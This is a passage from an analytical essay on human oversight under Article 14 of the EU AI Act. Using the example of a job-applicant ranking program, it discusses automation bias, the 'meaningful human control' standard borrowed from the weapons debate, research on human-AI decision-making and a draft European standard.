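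The description of the two checkers may come partly from data protection. They need "the necessary competence, training and authority", and Article 26 uses the same words for people who oversee other high-risk systems. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 count human involvement in an automated decision only if it is "meaningful" and comes from somebody with the "authority and competence" to change the decision. Because these words are common, the overlap is moderate evidence of a link. The guidelines do show that European officials had a civilian test of meaningful human involvement, with its own purpose, before the Commission began drafting the Act.

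The Act allows exceptions to its strictest form of oversight in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. These are the civilian fields in which a false match is most likely to end with an officer using force. Kiai and Heyns applied "meaningful human control" to policing for that reason in 2016.

### A program that ranks job applicants

Recruitment software is high-risk under the Act. A company has 400 applications for one post and buys a program that scores each from 0 to 100. It plans to interview the top 20 and reject the rest. A recruiter has four hours to oversee the program.

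The provider must tell the company what the program can and cannot do, for example that its scores are less reliable for people with gaps in their careers. The screen should help the recruiter interpret a score of 70, which may be a rank among the applicants rather than a 70 per cent chance of doing the job well. It should also warn against accepting the ranking automatically. The recruiter must be able to move an applicant up the list, ignore the ranking, or stop the program. A safe state would presumably mean that no rejection letters go out while the program is off. The company must choose a recruiter with competence, training and authority, and provide the necessary support. The two-person check does not apply, because the program does not identify people from a distance.

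All this can be in place without the recruiter reading a single application. Four hours for 400 people comes to 36 seconds each, and Article 14 sets no minimum review time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that the article covers the program's output but not its input. If the program misreads a scanned CV and misses ten years of experience, the recruiter can't detect the error from the low score alone.

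Sterz and colleagues also point out that a recruiter who has to both find the best candidates and prevent unfairness may hesitate to invite an applicant whom the program rates as weaker. Software could pick out the applicants who were obviously treated fairly, leaving fewer cases to check, but somebody would then have to oversee that software too.

Even a careful recruiter may not know what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from work by Langer and colleagues, in which a provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the promised 80. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and with so few people the gap could easily be due to chance. The recruiter has to decide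 whether the result is unfair. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed ratios, and it does not bind anyone to the provider's figure.

The oversight duty gives rejected applicants few powers. Article 86 of the Act gives them a right to an explanation of the program's role in certain decisions, and the GDPR gives them a right to human intervention if the decision was based solely on automated processing. Wilson and colleagues argue that the word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company can escape the rule by adding a person to the process. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the GDPR rule might still apply when a recruiter nearly always follows a program's ranking of applicants.

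### What a "meaningful control" standard would add

The answer depends on which version of the standard the company had to meet. The veto in the 2018 draft from the centre-right EPP would add almost nothing, because the recruiter can already override or stop the program.

Article 36's version would add a great deal. It called for human control over each individual attack, and the nearest equivalent here is each individual rejection. A person would have to actively initiate each one, knowing why the program had given the applicant a low score and what the rejection would mean. Under Asaro's conditions, the recruiter would also need time to think about each person. At five minutes each, the 400 applications would take more than 33 hours, which might defeat the purpose of buying the program. The company could save some of that time by letting the program choose people to invite and having the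 recruiter decide only on rejections, since the rejected applicants bear most of the harm.

The weapons texts also require accountability for the outcome. At the Geneva talks in March 2026, Stop Killer Robots repeated that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. Article 14 requires the company to be able to oversee the program but does not hold a particular person accountable for a wrong rejection. The tracing condition would often not be met here, because the provider's engineers would understand the program but only the recruiter would feel responsible for its use.

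There is an argument that the Act already demands most of this through the word "effectively". Sterz and colleagues treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms. For them, an overseer is effective only with four things:

- enough causal power over the system or its effects
- enough knowledge of the situation
- self-control
- intentions that fit the role

They hold that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. Their definition of self-control refers to Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, the theory behind the Delft account. They found matches in Article 14 for the first three conditions but almost none for the fourth, because the Act regulates actions, not motives.

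This is an outside interpretation of the law, so it does not show where the drafters got their ideas. It could still influence judges, who must decide what "effectively" means. A court that accepted it would fault a recruiter who has a working override button but only 36 seconds per person, because time pressure can remove both knowledge and power.

Even then, Article 14 would differ from the weapons campaign in treating oversight as a way of reducing risk. Many campaigners wanted human control over weapons even if machines made fewer mistakes, because they thought it wrong for a machine to decide who dies. If a program that ranks job applicants discriminated less than the recruiters it replaced, the Act's purpose could justify light supervision, but that would not satisfy someone who believes applicants deserve a human decision.

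### Can overseers do what the law expects?

Critics object that the law requires the form of control without evidence that people can exercise it. Wilson and colleagues call the practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing: a company mentions a human in the loop, customers feel reassured, and nobody asks what the human does. They cite Green, who reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world and found that policies on human oversight rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green also found that public agencies can use such policies to adopt flawed software and avoid blame for the harm. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal*, a 2022 paper on public services, criticized the draft because it included little about the overseers' own responsibilities.

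The broadest evidence Wilson and colleagues cite is a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred experimental studies. On average, combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. There were losses in decision tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating something. Adding a person made the outcome worse when the AI alone outperformed people alone. Otherwise, the combination did better than either.

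This suggests that as programs get better, a recruiter who reviews their decisions may overturn more good ones than bad ones. But the comparison sets a demanding standard for oversight, whose purpose under Article 14 is to reduce risks to safety and rights rather than raise average accuracy. A reviewer who overturns some correct rankings but catches a program that rejects every applicant over fifty may be worth having. The averages also come largely from people making decisions with a machine's advice, which is a different job from watching a system for malfunctions.

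The 2026 driving simulator study was closer to supervision, but it mostly measured whether drivers felt in control, and driving keeps a person busier than checking a list of scores. The duty in Article 14 does not yet apply, so there is no record of how it works.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the research is mixed and that it would be premature to give up on oversight. They cite studies in which people did catch a system's mistakes, among them one by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) on decisions made with erroneous algorithmic scores. Some methods seem to help:

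- Overseers who meet deliberate errors in training may recognise errors better later.
- People who judge a case before they see the program's answer are less likely to anchor on it, though they like such systems less.
- A program can offer a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set has a single answer, the program decides, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks this raised accuracy.

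Sterz and colleagues admit that training people and showing them how confident a program is have had inconsistent benefits. The second method would also be expensive for the company with 400 applications, because the recruiter would have to read them all first. Accountability can also backfire, since a recruiter who has to write a report after every override may stop overriding the program.

The other reply is legal. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot satisfy Article 14 just by warning overseers about automation bias, because the first paragraph requires oversight to be effective. A provider that never checks whether its warnings work has not met that standard. This seems the better reading. On that reading, nominal oversight breaches the law, so the critics' complaint becomes a reason to enforce it.

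Enforcement will be difficult, though. The law makes the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes, such as tiredness, workload and poor training. A single mistaken decision seldom proves bias, and recreating the situation in an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as time stamps. If these showed that a recruiter approved 400 rankings in ten minutes, an expert could form an opinion without an experiment.

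A strict approach to automation bias could also harm applicants. A provider worried about fines could design the program to cast doubt on everything it produces, and overseers might then reject good recommendations, so that some applicants lose interviews they deserved. Compliance is also hard to test. Inspectors can check whether a button works more easily than whether a tired person will press it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle such requirements.

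### What the draft European standard covers

The European standard for Article 14 is still a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, published the English version on 7 August 2026 for public comment until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the oversight standard as under development and one on the competence of professional AI ethicists as finished. Meanwhile, companies have guidance from national authorities, including a guideline on Article 14 by Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA.

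The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, in any sector, as the scope in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* states. It therefore has the same emphasis on providers as the Act. Its table of contents, published by DIN, covers several subjects that Article 14 leaves out or mentions only briefly:

| Article 14 | Subjects in the draft standard |
|---|---|
| No mention of time | Reaction timeframe; cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible |
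| No mention of workload | Overload and conflict; review of who has the task of oversight |
| Awareness of automation bias | Awareness, and testing for automation bias |
| Correct interpretation of outputs | Support for interpretation; training material |
| Disregarding, overriding, reversing and stopping | Separate functional requirements for each, including the transition to a safe state |
| Two people confirm a biometric match | Technical means to block unreviewed matches; independence and competence of the reviewers |

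Reaction time is the most important addition. Writers on weapons had argued, in discussions ranging from the "fire" button to Human Rights Watch's remarks on kill switches, that people without time to react have no real control. The draft may have taken the point from elsewhere, since engineers who design alarms also have to consider reaction times. A section on the subject could lead to a firm minimum for each use or to a line in a company's risk file, but only a firm minimum would help the 36-second recruiter.

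The section on testing for automation bias partly answers the critics' objection, because a provider would have to examine what people do with the system, not only what its manual tells them. Laux and Ruschemeier had wanted the standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. Following a standard gives a provider only a presumption of compliance, so a court could still find that a system that passed the tests was not effectively overseen in practice.

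The draft divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. These are closer to the Commission's White Paper than to the weapons debate, and they differ in how much they protect the person affected. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential, because the operator can still step in before the output takes effect. Retrospective review of the ranking program might reveal that it had marked down every applicant with a foreign degree, but only after the company had hired someone else. The company could then correct the program for the next vacancy.
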